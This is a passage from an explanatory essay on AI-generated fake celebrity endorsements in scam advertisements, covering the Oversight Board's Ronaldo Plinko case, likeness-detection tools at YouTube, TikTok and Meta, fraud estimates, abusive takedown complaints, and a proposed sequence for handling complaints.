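In September 2024 a Facebook user posted a video that appeared to show Ronaldo Nazário, a retired Brazilian footballer, recommending an app for Plinko, a game in which players drop a ball through a board of pegs. He appeared to say, in an imitation of his voice, that average players could earn more than a teacher or a bus driver. The voice did not match his lip movements, and the download link led to a different game.

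The Oversight Board's *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* describes a post that drew over 600,000 views and stayed up even though more than 50 users reported it. One user reported it as a scam and then appealed, but Meta did not prioritise either the report or the appeal for human review. The user then took the case to the Board.

The post also ran as a paid advertisement, although Meta's advertising rules banned it. Meta eventually disabled the advertisement but left the post up, because disabling an advertisement did not prompt anyone to check the post behind it. Meta removed the post only after the Board selected the case.

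Only Meta's specialist teams can enforce its rule against pretending to be a famous person, so ordinary reviewers could not have removed the post under that rule. The specialist teams can check whether the celebrity really made the endorsement, and Meta told the Board that ordinary reviewers in different regions might interpret "fake persona" differently. The video had no AI label because it carried no standard AI markers and the user had not disclosed the use of AI.

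On 22 May 2025 the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave the post up. It found that the post broke Meta's rules on fraud and misleading links, and that Meta should have removed it when users reported it. The Board also thought Meta was probably letting through a large amount of scam content to avoid blocking a few real endorsements. It recommended that ordinary reviewers enforce the rule using signs such as AI watermarks or sound that doesn't match the speaker's lips.

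Meta's concern about removing real endorsements is reasonable, since a reviewer can't tell from a video whether a footballer has signed a contract. But the Board pointed out that celebrities often have contacts at Meta or extra protection against mistaken removals. Meta could also ask the advertiser for proof of permission, which would be much easier than having every reviewer investigate.

The Board can order Meta to remove a post, but its recommendations are not binding. Meta's *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* (2025) said in August that the company was "assessing feasibility" and working on face-matching tools for reviewers. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta said it had widened the rule to cover unauthorised use of a famous person's image, and listed the recommendation as in progress. The new wording is better because a fake advertisement can use a celebrity's image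 without pretending to come from them. But the published rule still requires additional information or context before Meta enforces it, and enforcement was the main problem in Ronaldo's case.

### How likeness detection works

Other users had to report the Ronaldo video, but YouTube now has a likeness detection tool that helps people find AI videos of themselves. YouTube developed it with the talent agency CAA and tested it with well-known creators. In March 2026 it began a pilot with officials, political candidates and journalists. *Counterfeits, Likenesses, and TikTok Premium* (Caple, 2026) reports that by May the tool was available to all creators aged 18 or over.

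It works in five steps:

1. The person signs up and proves their identity. In the March pilot this took a government ID and a video selfie, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026).
2. YouTube searches AI-generated content for the person's face, much as its Content ID system searches for copyrighted material.
3. The person looks through the matches.
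4. If a video seems to break YouTube's privacy guidelines, the person can request its removal.
5. YouTube decides whether to remove it.

YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* says that "detection does not guarantee removal" and that the company preserves parody and satire, including satire of world leaders. YouTube's privacy guidelines list the factors it considers, including how realistic the video is, whether the uploader disclosed that it was synthetic, whether it is parody or satire, and whether it shows a public figure endorsing a product or candidate.

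A video version of the mock advertisement would have factors for and against removal, because it is both a realistic endorsement and a joke. The guidelines don't specify weights for these factors, so a comedian can't predict the result. But the factors are the right ones to consider, and the person depicted doesn't make the decision.

The tool cannot detect images that do not show a real person's face, so it would not have found the invented Swift fans. A search for realistic faces might also miss a caricature, although that would usually benefit satirists.

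TikTok now has a similar tool. It first tested the tool with some US creators, who took a live selfie and passed an ID check run by the verification company Jumio (Net Influencer, *TikTok Tests AI Likeness Detection Tool, Following YouTube's Playbook on Deepfakes*). The tool launched worldwide on 20 November for politicians and accounts with many followers, according to CNA's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026). Users who verify their identity can be notified of matches (Kitson, 2026, *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*).

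Meta uses face matching mainly against fraud. According to its *Testing new ways to combat scams*, if Meta suspects that an advertisement is a scam and detects what may be a public figure's face, it compares the face with the person's profile pictures. A match confirms who is in the advertisement but not whether they agreed to it. The system also doesn't check advertisements that nothing else has flagged as suspicious.

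### How much celebrity fraud involves AI

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of celebrity fraud that uses AI. The available figures cover either scams in general or deepfakes in particular, so they can't be used to calculate that share.

The largest figures come from internal Meta documents that Reuters reported on in November 2025. Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. According to the documents, Meta also showed users an estimated 15 billion advertisements a day with clear signs of fraud. Meta called the revenue estimate rough and too inclusive. The figures cover all kinds of scams, including many that involve neither celebrities nor AI.

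In 2025 the security company Surfshark put recorded losses from deepfake fraud since 2019 at $897 million. Deepfakes of famous people promoting investments accounted for $401 million of that, or 45%, which suggests that celebrities are central to deepfake fraud. The figures don't measure how often celebrity fraud uses deepfakes, because Surfshark left out scams that used ordinary photographs. Such scams are common and much older than image generators. The British consumer journalist Martin Lewis sued Facebook in 2018 over advertisements that used his name and picture without permission.

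The Oversight Board's research for the Ronaldo case has the same limitation. A search of Meta's advertising library found more than 3,900 active advertisements for Plinko apps, about 3,500 of them with videos. Several had AI-generated endorsements, including deepfakes of the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo, but the Board did not count these advertisements.

Scammers can also use AI without imitating a celebrity. In its threat report for the second half of the year, Meta (2026) described action against a network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used AI-generated posts to attract targets for gift-card fraud. The report's summary doesn't mention celebrities' faces.

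These figures don't show which image generators were used, and Meta could not use standard markers to trace the Ronaldo video because it had none. This makes it hard to judge how much fraud stricter rules at OpenAI or Google would prevent. A scammer who can't use one generator can also use another or edit a real photograph.

Meta has also tried to deter the advertisers. A scammer who can return under a new account loses little when a platform removes one advertisement. Engadget's *Meta sues advertisers in Brazil and China over 'celeb bait' scams* reported that Meta had enrolled more than 500,000 public figures in its facial recognition system. In the same campaign, Meta (2026) sent cease-and-desist letters to eight former business partners over abusive services, including fake offers to restore banned accounts.

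### Fast removal and abusive complaints

Platforms have the strongest reason to act quickly when a post is being used to take people's money. Removing the post a week later doesn't help a buyer who has already given card details to a fake shop. A mistaken removal usually does less harm to an honest seller, who can produce a contract and put the advertisement back.

Documents reported by Reuters suggest that Meta weighed these errors very differently. According to the report, Meta banned advertisers only if its systems were at least 95% certain they were committing fraud. That is a high standard for a permanent ban, but pausing an advertisement while somebody checks it should require much less certainty.

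Fast removal is more dangerous for criticism. In 2013 a Spanish firm acting for Ecuador's state broadcaster used a copyright complaint to get YouTube to remove a documentary by Pocho Álvarez. The film criticised the government's treatment of people who opposed mining, and included brief footage of President Rafael Correa. A politician could use a likeness complaint in the same way without owning any footage.

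Likeness detection also makes critics easier to find, because a minister can now receive a list of AI-generated videos instead of having to search for unflattering ones. YouTube's review is the main safeguard, but outsiders can't easily check it. Axios reported that the company declined to say who was in its March pilot, even when asked about Donald Trump. Platforms should publish how many requests they receive from politicians and how many they refuse.

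Removal deadlines can weaken this safeguard because they give platforms a reason to remove doubtful posts. The NO FAKES Act and AB 2655, a California law that a judge struck down, both include such deadlines.

The number of reports is a poor guide to urgency. The Ronaldo post attracted roughly one report for every 12,000 views, so a platform that waited for 50 reports would have acted only after about 600,000 views. Yet a politician's supporters could report a cartoon 50 times within minutes. A payment or a sales link is a better reason to act quickly because critics rarely need either, and complainants can't easily add one to somebody else's post.

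Platforms can therefore pause paid promotion and sales links within minutes and take longer to decide whether to remove the picture. Pausing a link prevents most of the financial harm without deleting any parody. Meta did something similar when it disabled the Ronaldo advertisement, but nobody then examined the post itself.

### A sequence for complaints

A platform could handle a complaint about a fabricated endorsement in this order:

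1. Save the whole post, including the caption, account, replies, any paid promotion and the page behind each link.
2. Check whether the post shows a real person backing something. If it only criticises the person, reject this complaint.
3. Check whether anyone is using the endorsement to collect money. If so, pause the promotion and the link, and ask the poster to prove that the person agreed. Remove the post if no proof arrives within a day.
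4. If no money is involved, ask whether a reasonable viewer of the whole post would believe the endorsement. If not, leave it up.
5. If a reasonable viewer would believe it, look for recognisable satire. If there is some, require a label that identifies the endorsement as fake. Otherwise, remove the post.
6. Explain the decision to both sides, let either appeal to a human reviewer, and look again if the caption, link or promotion changes.

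The one-day limit is a judgement call, and a platform might give a small business longer. The sequence also leaves out other rules, such as those on sexual images or threats, which may justify removal even when nobody would believe the endorsement.

Suppose the billionaire complains about the comedian's original post. It shows the billionaire endorsing a torch, so the complaint passes the second step. The post has no link or paid promotion, and its caption reads "Now even dimmer". A few people have asked where to buy the torch, but a reasonable viewer would see that a solar-powered torch for use at midnight is a joke. The post stays up without a new label.

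A week later, someone copies the picture into a new post with the caption "Half price until Sunday" and a link to a shop that charges $39. The platform pauses the link at the third step and asks for proof of the billionaire's agreement. It receives none, so it removes the post. It would do so whether the shop sends buyers a useless torch or nothing at all, because the post uses an endorsement the billionaire never gave.

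If the comedian had added the link to sell real novelty torches, the platform would pause the post in the same way. Even if the comedian were honest and every buyer understood the joke, the post would be using the billionaire's face to sell a product. The comedian could restore the original post by removing the link, or sell the torches separately without the picture.

The platform should not delete the comedian's original just because a scammer copied it. After the Ronaldo decision, Meta said it would act on other posts only if the content was identical and "in the same context". That is the right condition here, because a system that matched only the pictures could remove the original along with a scammer's copy that links to a shop.
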